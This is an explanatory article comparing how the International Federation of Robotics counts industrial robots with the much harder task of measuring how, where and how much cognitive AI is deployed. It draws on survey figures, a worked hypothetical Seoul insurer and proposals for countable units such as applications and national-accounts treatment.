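# Why tracking the deployment of cognitive AI is harder than tracking industrial robots

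## What does it mean to track AI deployment, and who needs to know?

Tracking AI deployment means finding out how much artificial intelligence an economy uses, who uses it and what they use it for. Anyone can look up the equivalent figures for industrial robots. South Korea has 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with a world average of 152. Those numbers come from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* (2026), a Spanish trade-press report on the yearly statistics of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. Korean factories installed 30,000 new robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

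Nobody can look up how much work AI software does in Korean offices, but there are estimates of how many people use it. The Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, surveyed 5,512 employees and found that 51.8% used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) for their work, according to HRM Asia's *Over half of South Korea's workforce now uses GenAI*. Microsoft's think tank put the country's usage rate at 37.1% for early 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Records 37.1% AI Usage Rate...Fastest Growth Worldwide* (2026). Neither figure measures how much work the software does, because an employee who asks a chatbot for a synonym once a month counts the same as a colleague who has it do half the job.

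### How cognitive AI reaches its users

Cognitive AI is AI software that performs information work such as writing, coding, analysis and decision-making. A robot that welds car doors is not cognitive AI, however sophisticated its controls, because its work is physical.

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody uses the model. Language models read and write in tokens, small pieces of text that are often only part of a word, and developers commonly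 bill business customers by the token. Anyone tracking deployment mostly wants to know where inference happens, how much of it there is, and what it is for.

A hypothetical insurer in Seoul has 400 employees. Some of them use a chat product such as ChatGPT in a browser, a few through a company account and others through private accounts the firm doesn't know about. Overnight, the claims system sends scanned letters to a developer's model and gets summaries back through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model without a person at a chat window.

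AI also comes built into other software. After an update, the insurer's email program has a button that drafts replies. The email program's supplier pays an AI developer for the inference, and the insurer may never learn which developer it is.

The insurer uses an open-weight model for medical records, which it does not want to send outside the company. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, and the developer gets no record of that use. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall these models after release.

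AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and passing tasks to other agents among the things they do. An insurer's AI agent, for example, might receive a claim for a broken phone, look up the policy, ask the customer for a receipt and propose a payment. An agent can run on an API, inside a bought product or on an open-weight model, so traces of its use may appear in any of those places.

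The chat company, the API developer, the email supplier and the insurer's own servers each hold only part of the record of AI use. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, describes much usage data as "proprietary, inconsistently logged, or embedded in broader IT systems".

### Five things people call deployment

Deployment means putting an AI system to work on real tasks, whether by selling access to it, building it into a product or using it in-house. In-house use is easy to forget, and it can begin before any customer sees the model. People use the word "deployment" for at least five different quantities. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues combines two of them, putting a system into operational use and "making it available to users in real-world settings". These two can differ, as they do at the insurer on the first morning.

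When an office software supplier switches on an AI assistant for all 400 employees of a company, availability rises from zero to 100% before anyone has used it. A press release about a rollout to thousands of staff likewise reports only availability.

The adoption rate is the share of firms, workers or people who report or show any use of AI in a stated period. By the end of January, 120 of the insurer's 400 employees have tried the assistant, so adoption among workers is 30%. In a survey of firms, the insurer counts as one adopter, just as it would if only the managing director had used the assistant. The rate also depends on how the question is worded. In the Bank of Korea's survey, 63.5% of employees had tried generative AI, nearly 12 percentage points more than the share who used it for work.

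Intensity of use is how much users use AI, measured for example in hours, tasks or tokens. An official Korean panel survey for 2025 measured it separately from adoption. It found that 38.9% of South Koreans had used generative AI and that those who had used it averaged 49.6 minutes a day, as Son (2025) reported for the news site DigitalToday. But measuring the time people spend with AI misses use that runs without a person. Suppose the insurer's 120 users each use 5,000 tokens on a working day, or 600,000 in total. The claims system sends 5,000 documents of 3,000 tokens each through the API every night, or 15 million tokens. That is 25 times as many tokens as the employees use, and a survey of employees would not count them.

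In March the insurer changes one setting so that the software settles claims under 500,000 won by itself. Until then, the model recommended whether to pay a claim and a claims handler decided. The change delegates thousands of decisions a year without affecting availability, adoption or the token count. In other cases, it is less clear whether a decision has been delegated. A handler who approves 300 recommendations a day at ten seconds each is formally in charge. But people tend to trust AI output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias, and where this bias is strong, the approval screen records decisions as human when the model effectively made them.

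Effects are the resulting changes in output, jobs, wages and errors. They can appear long after use begins. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies, found that 56.5% of Korean firms that had adopted AI said it had replaced specific tasks. In a survey of Korean firms, 95.5% reported no change so far in the workforce of the department or team. The Bank of Korea estimated in June 2026 that generative AI saved about 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week but found no increase in real output, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*. Effects can also occur where AI isn't deployed. If the insurer stops sending contracts to a translation agency because the assistant translates well enough, the agency loses work without using any AI itself.

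Confusing these quantities leads to errors. For example, a claim that AI deployment doubled last year means very little without knowing which quantity doubled. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) reviews the data researchers have on AI in firms and concludes that the choice of dataset can change the answer. Some datasets capture the invention of AI and others its use, some cover in-house work and others outsourcing, and some reflect what investors believe more than what firms do.

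### Who needs the numbers, and for which decision

Labour ministries have to decide where to spend retraining money and whether unemployment insurance needs to cover more people. A national adoption rate is little help with either decision. Ministries need to know how heavily each occupation uses AI and how that use affects employment, since the direction of the effect is not obvious in advance. In the OECD's Korean data, 37% of small and medium-sized firms reported a worker shortage in the previous two years, and 27% of those, or about one in ten of all small and medium-sized firms in the data, said generative AI helped to make up for it. A ministry that assumed all such use displaced workers could end up retraining people to leave occupations where employers are already short of staff.

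Safety regulators care most about delegation, because they decide which uses to inspect and when to intervene. Developers including Amazon, Google and OpenAI have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, which commits them to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as Bengio and colleagues note. But to work out how often AI fails, regulators also need to know how many decisions have been delegated to it. Forty wrongly refused claims are a scandal if an insurer's software decided 400 cases, but if it decided four million, the software may well be more accurate than the people it replaced.

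Security agencies want to find a small number of users who would rather stay hidden, so that they can decide whom to investigate and what to defend first. It hardly matters for this purpose whether 37% or 52% of Koreans use a chatbot, because averages don't identify these users. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and open-weight models let them do so without a developer monitoring them.

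Competition authorities rule on mergers and abuse of market power, so they need market shares and some idea of which companies depend on which. An insurer may believe it buys AI from four suppliers. If three of them pass its requests on to the same developer, the market is far more concentrated than it appears from the insurer's invoices.

Tracking is hardest when states want to check one another's commitments. Suppose two governments agree to keep AI agents out of certain military decisions, or to limit the computing power used for some kind of system. To decide whether to keep honoring the agreement, each government needs evidence that the other cannot forge but is willing to share. A survey would be worthless here because the respondent has a strong incentive to lie.

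### Three tests for an indicator

Nobody observes all AI deployment, so these bodies all have to rely on indicators, which are observable proxies such as survey answers, chip sales or token counts. An indicator can fail by being wrong, being easy to manipulate, or revealing too much information.

An indicator is valid to the degree that it moves with the thing it is meant to measure and with nothing else. Suppose the insurer switches to a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its token count rises steeply even though it processes the same number of claims. Survey results can also shift for reasons unrelated to what they measure. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry polled 3,000 wage workers and estimated that generative AI saved them 8.4 hours a week, according to the news report *Generative AI cuts work hours by 17% on average* (2026). The Bank of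 Korea's figure was 1.5 hours. Time saved alone can't explain a gap of more than five to one, so the choice of respondents, the wording or the method of estimation must be affecting at least one of the figures.

Gaming means changing the measured number without changing the underlying activity, usually because something depends on the number. The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. For example, an employer who hands out step counters will get a fair idea of how much the staff walk. Once the employer pays a bonus for 10,000 steps a day, some staff will raise their counts without walking more, such as by attaching the counter to a dog.

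With AI, the pressure can push reported use up or down. If head office tells the insurer's managers to get adoption up to 80%, staff will open the assistant once a month for something trivial. If a new law instead makes firms register every automated decision, the insurer can hire a clerk to click "approve" and report that it has none. An indicator's past accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its future accuracy. It may be accurate only while nobody acts on it, and most of the bodies that want these numbers plan to act on them.

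An indicator intrudes on privacy to the extent that whoever collects it can learn about people and firms from it. The insurer's monthly token total reveals next to nothing. A breakdown by department would show a rival something about how the firm works. The text of the requests is the best available record of which decisions the software made and on what grounds, so it comes closest to a valid measure of delegation, but it also exposes the most, including customers' diagnoses.

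When a company objects to tracking on privacy grounds, it helps to ask whose privacy is at stake. Bengio and colleagues define privacy as a person's right to control how others access or process data about them, which covers the insurer's customers and employees but not the insurer. Firms have trade secrets, and sometimes good reasons to keep them, but a company that simply prefers not to be watched can also cite its customers' privacy. Robot statistics seldom raise this question, since a supplier that reports selling forty welding robots to a car plant discloses nothing about anyone's health and very little about any worker's day.

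## How are industrial robots counted, and how good is the count?

Robot suppliers report their installations to the IFR's statistical department in Frankfurt, which publishes the totals once a year. A United Nations commission began collecting these figures in 1973, and the IFR took over the work between 2003 and 2005. In September 2026, the IFR announced that factories around the world had 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, including 354,000 (59%) in China.

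The figure for annual installations is close to a direct count. The IFR uses installations to estimate the operational stock, the number of robots in use at the end of the year. Robot density is that stock divided by the number of manufacturing employees, which comes from other sources, so the densities of 152 for the world and 1,066 for South Korea include any errors in the installation, stock and employment figures.

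### What counts as an industrial robot

The IFR takes its definition of an industrial robot from ISO 8373, the International Organization for Standardization's standard vocabulary for robotics. An industrial robot is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes, or directions of straight or rotary movement. Müller (2025) explains these terms in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's yearbook. "Automatically controlled" means that the robot follows a program and doesn't need a person with a joystick. "Reprogrammable" means that its owner can change its movements without altering the mechanics, and "multipurpose" means that the owner can refit it for a different job.

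Lifts, conveyor belts and looms don't count as industrial robots, however much labour they save. The IFR also leaves out equipment that serves a single machine and takes its commands from that machine, such as a loader on a lathe. But it counts the robots that move silicon wafers around chip factories, because they have their own control systems.

Mobile robots are harder to classify. Vehicles that carry parts around a factory usually have fewer than three axes and cannot handle objects, so the IFR counts them as service robots and publishes their numbers separately. If a manufacturer mounts a robot arm on such a vehicle, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot. It counts an industrial arm that mixes drinks in a bar as both.

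These rules exclude a lot of automation. At the end of 2019, Amazon had more than 200,000 mobile robots in its warehouses, equal to about 7% of the world's industrial robots at the time, but none of them qualified as industrial robots. The IFR's industrial robot figures are therefore little help in judging how automated a warehouse company is. For tracking one kind of machine over time, keeping the definition roughly constant matters more than how much it covers. When ISO loosened the distinction between industrial and service robots in 2021, the IFR kept its own classification by application and mechanical type.

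### How suppliers report

Each supplier fills in two questionnaires, as Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) explain in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, a study of the IFR's database. In one, the supplier reports how many robots it installed in each country for each application, such as welding or packing. In the other, it reports the same robots by the customer's industry. Both questionnaires have a separate sheet for each of six types of robot, so the totals for each country and type should match, and the IFR checks that they do. Because the questionnaires are separate, the results show how many robots in Germany weld and how many work in car plants, but not how many weld in car plants.

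Ten robotics associations, including those of China, Japan and North America, also collect figures on their own markets. The IFR compares these with what suppliers reported directly and uses them to fill in for companies that didn't report. It then removes double counts.

The IFR's constitution requires member companies to report, and the IFR invites all other suppliers to do so. The longer version of the database study, Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021), lists 20 members that made industrial robots and cites earlier research that put the IFR's coverage at more than 90% of the world market.

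That coverage figure is several years old, and the market has changed since. Chinese suppliers installed 195,000 robots in their home country in 2025, close to a third of the world total. China's robotics association passes their figures to the IFR but, according to Müller, can legally report only on its members. The count will therefore miss any Chinese manufacturer that doesn't belong to the association and ignores the IFR's invitation. There may be few such companies, but they are now the most likely source of a large gap in the count.

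The IFR wants to know when and where a factory put each robot to work. Suppliers often know only when and where they shipped it, so the IFR accepts shipment figures when it can't get this information. Suppose a Japanese manufacturer ships 40 welding robots to Germany in November. They go to a system integrator, a company that builds robots into production lines, which delivers the finished line to a car plant in Slovakia in March. The shipment figures add 40 robots to Germany's count for the first year, when they belong in Slovakia's count for the second. Germany's stock will then be too high, and Slovakia's too low, for more than a decade.

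Müller describes why suppliers find it hard to correct such errors. Some integrators have signed non-disclosure agreements with their customers and refuse to say where the robots went, and retailers may not know where they went. Even when a manufacturer sells directly, it may not learn what the robot does, because a customer who sets up an easy-to-program robot without help has little reason to report back. The errors also affected national totals for years. Robots for Canada and Mexico usually went to the United States first, and the American figures included both countries until 2011.

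### Which figures the IFR hides

Antitrust law limits what competing robot manufacturers may learn about each other's sales, so the IFR doesn't disclose any figure based on fewer than four non-zero observations. If only two companies had sold robots in a category, each could subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's. With four, a company can work out only its three rivals' combined sales.

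When the IFR hides a figure, it keeps the robots in the overall total but moves them to a vaguer category. In Müller's example, only three companies sold robots for metal casting in a country, so the database shows zero for metal casting and adds the robots to "handling unspecified". If that category also fails the test, the robots move to "unspecified", which gives no information about their use. For small markets, the IFR often combines countries instead, such as Australia and New Zealand.

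A zero in the database can thus mean either that nobody sold any robots or that three companies did. Jurkat and colleagues warn that from 2014 onwards the figures for countries may not add up to the totals for continents or the world, because the IFR doesn't apply the rule to those totals. It doesn't apply the rule to the stock either, so a country's stock can grow in a year for which the database shows no installations.

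In return for this inconvenience, suppliers report sales figures that they would not show a competitor. Only the statistical department's staff see the raw data. Everyone else gets the headline totals free but has to pay for the detail. The price list for IFR's *World Robotics 2026* lists the report with database access at €2,500.

### How the IFR estimates the stock

Suppliers know when a robot is installed, but the IFR gets no report when it is retired. For every country except Japan, the IFR assumes that each robot works for exactly 12 years and calculates the stock as the sum of the last 12 years of installations. Japan's robot association supplies its own estimate, which Jurkat and colleagues describe as roughly the sum of the last 10 years of installations.

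A simplified version of the sum shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose that factories installed 600,000 robots in the latest year and that installations had grown by 7% a year until then. That is close to the real trend, since the 542,000 robots that the IFR counted for 2024 were more than double the number ten years earlier, and doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7%. Factories would have installed about 561,000 robots the year before and about 524,000 the year before that. For a service life of N years, the stock is:

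600,000 × (1 − 1.07^−N) / (1 − 1.07^−1)

| Service life | Where the number comes from | Resulting stock |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | US tax rules, and German tax rules for the car industry | 2.6 million |
| 12 years | The IFR's assumption | 5.1 million |
| 15 years | A pilot study with robot manufacturers in 2000 | 5.8 million |

The 12-year result is close to the published 5 million. But the same installations could also leave half as many working robots, or nearly a million more, depending on how long robots last.

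Five years is probably too short for an ordinary industrial robot. Tax rules set how fast a company may write off a machine, and Müller points out that owners can refurbish robots and keep using them. The 15-year figure has better evidence, but that evidence is about 25 years old. Since then, manufacturers have begun selling low-cost robots, which Müller expects to last less than five years. The true average may have risen or fallen, and Müller thinks it will not be feasible to observe the real stock comprehensively for the foreseeable future.

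The latest results also contain an implicit estimate of how many robots went out of service. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock rose by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 must have left the count. Nobody reported these robots as retired; most were installed in 2013 and dropped out of the count at a set age, whether or not they were still in use.

Many economists reject the IFR's assumption that a robot keeps its full value for 12 years and then loses it all at once. They start with the IFR's stock in an early year, add new installations and subtract a fixed percentage every year, typically 10%. Jurkat and colleagues tried 5%, 10% and 15% and found that 5% came closest to the IFR's own series. A 10% rate therefore gives a noticeably smaller stock than the IFR publishes.

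This choice also affects comparisons between countries, because countries where installations are growing fast have younger robots. Cutting the service life from 12 years to five would remove 58% of the stock in a country with flat installations, but only 33% in one where installations had grown by 20% a year. Korea's installations have stayed around 31,000 a year since 2019, while China's grew by 20% in 2025, so a shorter service life would shrink Korea's lead over China.

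### How the number of workers changes robot density

Robot density makes large and small economies comparable, but the errors in the IFR's figures have also been most visible there. The IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* ranked China 22nd in 2024, with 166 robots per 10,000 employees, even though Chinese factories had installed another 295,000 robots that year.

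The IFR had switched to updated employment data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. Its earlier employment figures came from the China Statistical Yearbook, according to Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1000 employees* (2026). For a stock of about 2 million robots, a density of 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees implies some 43 million employees, while a density of 166 implies about 120 million. The latest density, 193, ranks China 19th and uses data from its National Economic Census, Interempresas reports.

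China is so large that the revision also lowered the world average, from 162 for 2023 to 132 for 2024. The world's stock of robots grew over that period, but someone comparing the two press releases might think it had shrunk by nearly a fifth.

Korea's published density has also fluctuated, from 1,012 for 2023 to 1,220 for 2024 and then down to 1,066 for 2025. Korea adds about 31,000 robots a year to a stock of more than 300,000, which is too few to increase the stock by a fifth in one year, so employment figures probably account for much of the movement. Müller warns that these figures arrive late and that the IFR often has to use preliminary ones and revise them afterwards. Comparing countries within one edition of the statistics is safer than comparing one country's density across several.

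### What one robot stands for

The most thorough criticism of the database comes from people close to it, who had little reason to exaggerate its flaws. Schneider worked at the engineering association that hosts the IFR's statistical department, and the IFR's web page for *World Robotics Industrial Robots* now lists Jurkat among the department's staff.

One of their main objections is that every robot counts as one. A small arm that picks up biscuits adds as much to the total as a large one that lifts car bodies, and a robot from 1993 counts the same as one from 2019 that may do the work of several older ones. The IFR once tried to measure improvements in robots with a price index that adjusted for speed, reach, accuracy and payload. On that index, a robot in 2005 cost less than a quarter of what an equivalent one would have cost in 1990. The IFR then ended the series because it took too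 much work and raised confidentiality problems.

Prices suggest how much this can matter when comparing countries. In 2019 the average new robot cost about $49,700 in Germany and $21,700 in Korea, according to Jurkat and colleagues. At those prices, Korea's 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees would be worth about $23 million, about the same as Germany's 469. The calculation is rough, because the robots date from many different years and a cheaper robot may be just as capable. But Korea's lead in the rankings may largely reflect a preference for smaller and cheaper machines.

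The robot is also only about a third of the cost of a working installation. The rest goes on computers, software and surrounding equipment, which the count excludes, so two factories with ten robots each can have spent very different sums on automation.

Another weakness is that suppliers often don't know, or the IFR cannot disclose, which industry uses a robot. Between 1993 and 2019, an average of 19.7% of the world's stock was not assigned to an industry. The average across countries was higher, at 45.2%, because small markets have the largest gaps. The share was 5% in Germany and 92% in Australia. The data have improved, with the country average falling from 74.3% in the years up to 2004 to 33.9% afterwards, but a study that covers the 1990s still has to guess which industries used many of the robots.

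Finally, the IFR counts only robots that are sold, so it misses those that manufacturers build and use in their own factories.

### Asking the factories

Official surveys can check the suppliers' figures by asking factories directly. Germany's Institute for Employment Research, which belongs to the Federal Employment Agency, surveys nearly 16,000 workplaces in its Establishment Panel. In 2019 it added questions about the number and type of robots each workplace used. *Micro Data on Robots from the IAB Establishment Panel* (Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) adds up the answers by industry and compares them with the IFR's figures.

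The comparison is useful because suppliers and factories make different mistakes. A supplier may not know that an integrator sent a robot abroad, but a factory manager knows whether it is on the shop floor. The survey can also pick up robots that a company built for itself and robots still running after twelve years. But a manager may count a machine that doesn't meet the ISO definition of a robot. Customs records are a weaker check, especially in Germany, because they miss robots bought from domestic manufacturers.

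A survey also shows how unevenly robots are spread, which supplier data can't reveal because they don't go below the level of the industry. Germany has the third-highest robot density in the world, but Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier found in *Robot Adoption at German Plants* that only 1.55% of its plants, and 8.22% of its manufacturing plants, used any robots in 2018. IFR's *Who is Using Robots in Germany?* reports that a small number of plants had most of the robots.

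This concentration makes surveys less reliable for estimating the total. If a few car plants own a large part of the national stock, the estimate depends heavily on which of them are in the sample. Supplier reports cover nearly every sale, so they give a better total, though plant surveys are better for finding out who has the robots. Jurkat and colleagues, who also looked at trade statistics and company surveys from several countries, concluded that these sources complement the IFR's data.

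### Why the count works

The IFR's method is flawed but gives a usable count, largely because robots are easy to track. A small number of companies make most of them, so a questionnaire to suppliers covers nearly the whole market. A robot costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the full installation about three times as much, so the seller has an invoice and the buyer remembers the purchase. A robot also usually stays where it is installed for years, so its arrival can be tied to a date and a place. Finally, engineers broadly agree on what an industrial robot is. AI software has no agreed unit and lacks most of these other advantages.

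Suppliers also have little to gain by misreporting. The IFR never publishes a company's figures, so an inflated number would not impress customers or investors. The IFR says it collects the data for the robotics industry. Manufacturers want to know how fast their markets are growing, and a false figure would make the statistics less useful to all of them, including the supplier that sent it.

Many of the remaining errors also distort trends less than levels. If the IFR missed the same 10% of robots every year, its estimate of the stock would be too low but its growth rate would be right. Such an error matters little when economists ask whether industries that added robots faster also changed in other ways. Two influential studies used the data for such questions. *Robots at Work* (2018), by Graetz and Michaels, studied productivity, and *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Acemoglu and Restrepo,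 studied jobs and wages in the United States. Errors that change over time are a bigger problem for this research, and the database has some, including a change of definition in Japan's figures between 2000 and 2001. Jurkat and colleagues still call it the only reliable source of comparable data for many countries over a long period.

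## Why does cognitive AI have no unit like the robot?

Counting requires a rule for where one item ends and the next begins. Robots are easy to count because manufacturers build and ship them as separate machines. For AI software, a statistician could count models, copies, chips, users, requests or tasks, and each choice gives a different picture of who uses AI and how much.

### What a robot has and a model lacks

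A manufacturer has to build every robot it sells, whereas an AI developer can duplicate a model by copying a file, at almost no cost. Developers start more copies when demand rises and shut them down when it falls, so the number running depends as much on the time of day as on adoption. Customers buy access rather than copies, so there is no invoice for each copy either.

Counting models instead gives tiny numbers. In the spring of 2025, all of ChatGPT's users shared a handful of models. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025), a paper on AI in economic statistics, gives an estimate of 400 million weekly users for that period.

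Chips are physical, but they don't correspond one-to-one with AI systems. One conversation can run on hardware in several places, and one chip can process many conversations at once, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper about what counts as a single AI.

The computing may also happen far from the user. A Korean car plant's robots work on site, but the Seoul insurer's requests might go to a data centre in Japan one day and one in Oregon the next. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the international rules for national accounts, says that shifting workloads make it hard to know where computing took place. Spending is easier to track across borders than the computing itself.

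AI agents make the boundaries even less clear. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that lets an agent speed up its internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later, the FBI wants to know who got into a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies could be counted as one agent or 18, and the cheaper agents no longer exist.

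Arbel and colleagues suggest creating a unit by law, a corporation that AIs run and identifiable humans own. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate. A registry could count these corporations, but the total would be easy to manipulate because a company might put all its agents into one corporation or spread them across fifty.

Robots also do fairly specific jobs, so researchers can sort them by function, as Lee points out. A welding robot mostly welds, whereas an employee can use the same chat product to draft a letter and then repair a spreadsheet.

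A manufacturer also knows when it has bought a robot, but a purchasing manager who renews Microsoft 365 or Adobe Acrobat for other reasons may not know that the firm has acquired an AI system.

Finally, a robot stays the same robot until somebody removes it, whereas a developer can replace an AI model overnight under the same product name, without scrapping anything. The IFR's assumption that robots last 12 years is rough, but it is hard to think of even a rough equivalent for AI. The UN's draft chapter suggests a long service life for AI that learns from experience, because it may get better with use. But a developer may withdraw a model within a year or two because a better one has come out.

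### Counting one insurer's AI

Suppose the insurer in Seoul has six robot arms in a warehouse for damaged goods. It also has 400 chat licences, an API tool that handles 10,000 claims a month, an AI feature in its accounting program, and an open-weight model on its own server for medical records.

The six robots are simple to count. For the AI software, suppose 120 employees used the chat product last month. Each sent ten requests a day over 20 working days, and a typical task took four requests. The claims tool ran without an operator and summarised 5,000 documents a night for 30 nights, with 15 documents per claim. The accounting feature checked 6,000 invoices for eight accountants, and the open-weight model summarised 2,000 medical records for 12 assessors. None of these 20 people used the chat product.

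| What is counted, for one month | Chat product | Claims tool | Accounting feature | Open-weight model | Total | Claims tool's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Users | 120 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 140 | 0% |
| Requests | 24,000 | 150,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 182,000 | 82% |
| Tasks | 6,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 24,000 | 42% |

The claims tool could therefore account for none of the insurer's AI use or for most of it. Each row also depends on a choice that others could reasonably make differently. If the chat product, the claims tool and the accounting feature all run on one developer's model, the insurer has four systems but only two models. If each licence counts as an installation, the total is 403. In the row for tasks, each claim is one task, but if each summarised document were a task, the claims tool's share would rise from 42% to 91%.

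The insurer couldn't even fill in the table by itself, because the accounting program's supplier sends the 6,000 requests for invoice checks and the insurer sees only the results.

### A better model leaves the counts unchanged

Suppose the developer releases a better model and the insurer switches the claims tool to it. The old model made a serious mistake in one claim out of ten, so clerks reread every file. The new one makes one in 500, so the clerks start to read only the files it flags. The AI has taken over much of the clerks' work, yet the insurer still has four systems, 140 users, 182,000 requests and 24,000 tasks.

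Robot counts also ignore quality, as Jurkat and colleagues complain. But if the insurer replaced its six robot arms with better ones, the supplier would report six new installations, whereas a change of AI model may not even produce a new invoice.

Prices show roughly how much improvement a simple count can miss. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices for AI that writes text and code, and estimated each model's capability from 4,605 scores on standard tests. Zhu then calculated the price trend from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways.

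Prices fell about 7% a year when each model's own price was followed from month to month, but about 40% a year when capability was held constant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 59%. The average list price of the tested models rose slightly over the period. All of the 40% fall came from better models going on sale at similar prices, and half of the total change occurred in two months, February and September 2025. A statistician following the same products through those months would have recorded almost no change.

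### Counting uses instead of systems

Lee argues that the number of systems often matters less than how people use AI across workflows, how reliable it is there and how it changes who does what. A workflow is a sequence of tasks, such as everything the insurer does between receiving a claim and paying it. Before the new model arrived, AI summarised the documents and people did the rest. Afterwards, AI also did most of the checking. Someone who tracked the workflow would notice this change, but no row of the table shows it.

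But workflows are hard to count. One insurer may divide claim handling into five steps and another into twelve, so the share of steps that AI performs wouldn't be comparable between them. Lee is writing about what researchers should try to predict, and gives no rule for where one workflow stops and another starts.

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, proposes the application as something closer to a countable unit. An application is a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose within one organisation. For example, the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone. KPMG gave it 200,000 pages of internal records about moving clients from one software system to another. Coding errors fell by half and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. A rival could buy the same assistant without getting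 the same results, because it wouldn't have KPMG's records, yet the two firms would look identical in a count of systems.

Castellacci describes each application along four dimensions and checked whether 44 recent studies of AI in firms had considered them.

| Dimension | Possible values | How many of the 44 studies consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New to the firm only, or new to its market | All, but only by studying either adoption or invention |
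| Sourcing | Built in-house or bought | 17 |
| Objective | Efficiency, serving customers, or searching for new knowledge | 4 |
| Technology | Analytical (predicts from structured data), perceptual (interprets images, sound or sensor data) or generative | 13 |

Together these values give 36 types of application. The gap in the third row matters most for finding a unit, because an application is defined partly by its purpose. If 40 of 44 studies don't record what firms use AI for, nobody can use those studies to count the firms' applications.

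Governments can collect such information by making reporting compulsory. US federal agencies have to report their uses of AI, and their 2025 inventory lists 3,611. But only 1,140 of the records had enough detail for Castellacci to classify them by sourcing, objective and technology, and none of them had a field for novelty.

At the insurer, the claims tool, the invoice checks and the medical summaries would each count as one application. The chat product might add three more, if staff use it to write to customers, translate contracts and repair spreadsheets. To reach that total of six, somebody would first have to ask staff what they use the chat product for and decide whether letters to customers and letters to doctors have the same purpose.

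Castellacci's unit has other limits. When one organisation builds a system and another uses it, each has a separate application, so a national total would count some systems twice. An application that is new to its market becomes an ordinary one as soon as a competitor copies it, even if the firm changes nothing. A count of applications also does not measure their size, and Castellacci says that the significance of an organisation's applications matters as well as their number.

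The insurer's change of model wouldn't alter the number or type of applications. The four dimensions also don't cover how much a firm delegates to AI, which is what safety regulators most need to know. Castellacci regards agents as a way of deploying existing technology and leaves them out of the framework. The framework is therefore better suited to explaining why firms get such different results from AI than to finding out which decisions they have handed over. It is also untested as an explanation, and Castellacci presents the mix of applications within firms as one of several possible reasons for conflicting estimates.

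### Robots differ and software is intangible

Robots also vary enormously in quality, but statisticians can still count them. *Measuring Robot Quality*, a study of Japanese robots from 1990 to 2018, compared ordinary price indices with one that the Bank of Japan had adjusted for quality. It found that robot quality improved about 3 percentage points a year more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The researchers could start with the number of robots and what they cost, then adjust for quality, but with AI it is unclear what to adjust.

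Software is a better precedent, because it has no physical unit either and statisticians have long measured it in money. The System of National Accounts, the international rules behind GDP, has treated computer software as an asset since its 1993 edition (van de Ven, 2022). The UN Economic and Social Council brought in the latest edition with its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). That edition classifies AI as a special type of software, and the draft chapter encourages countries to report it separately.

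National accountants would treat the insurer's purchases in very different ways:

- Chat licences that run for a year and renew automatically can count as a software asset. Shorter licences count as a service that the insurer uses up.
- The claims tool is a service, because the insurer pays for each use.
- The accounting feature has no price of its own, so its cost disappears into the cost of the accounting program.
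- The open-weight model was free to download. The staff time spent on setting it up might count as investment in software, while the server counts as equipment.
- The robot arms remain equipment even if AI controls them.

The rule for the robot arms comes from *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts. In its example, a farmer buys a self-driving tractor, and statisticians count the purchase as a tractor.

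A separate figure for AI assets might therefore include the insurer's chat licences and a few weeks of staff time, but not the claims tool. If the insurer switched to monthly chat licences, most of the remaining AI investment would drop out of the figure too, even though the insurer would be using AI just as much.

Coyle and Poquiz report that business surveys tend to combine AI services with other software and that statistical agencies don't collect data on which AI services firms buy. They also doubt that better purchase data would be enough. If statisticians had tracked purchases during the Industrial Revolution, they would have seen the cotton industry buying more steam engines and producing more cotton. To see the rise of the factory system, they would have had to count factories and urban textile workers.

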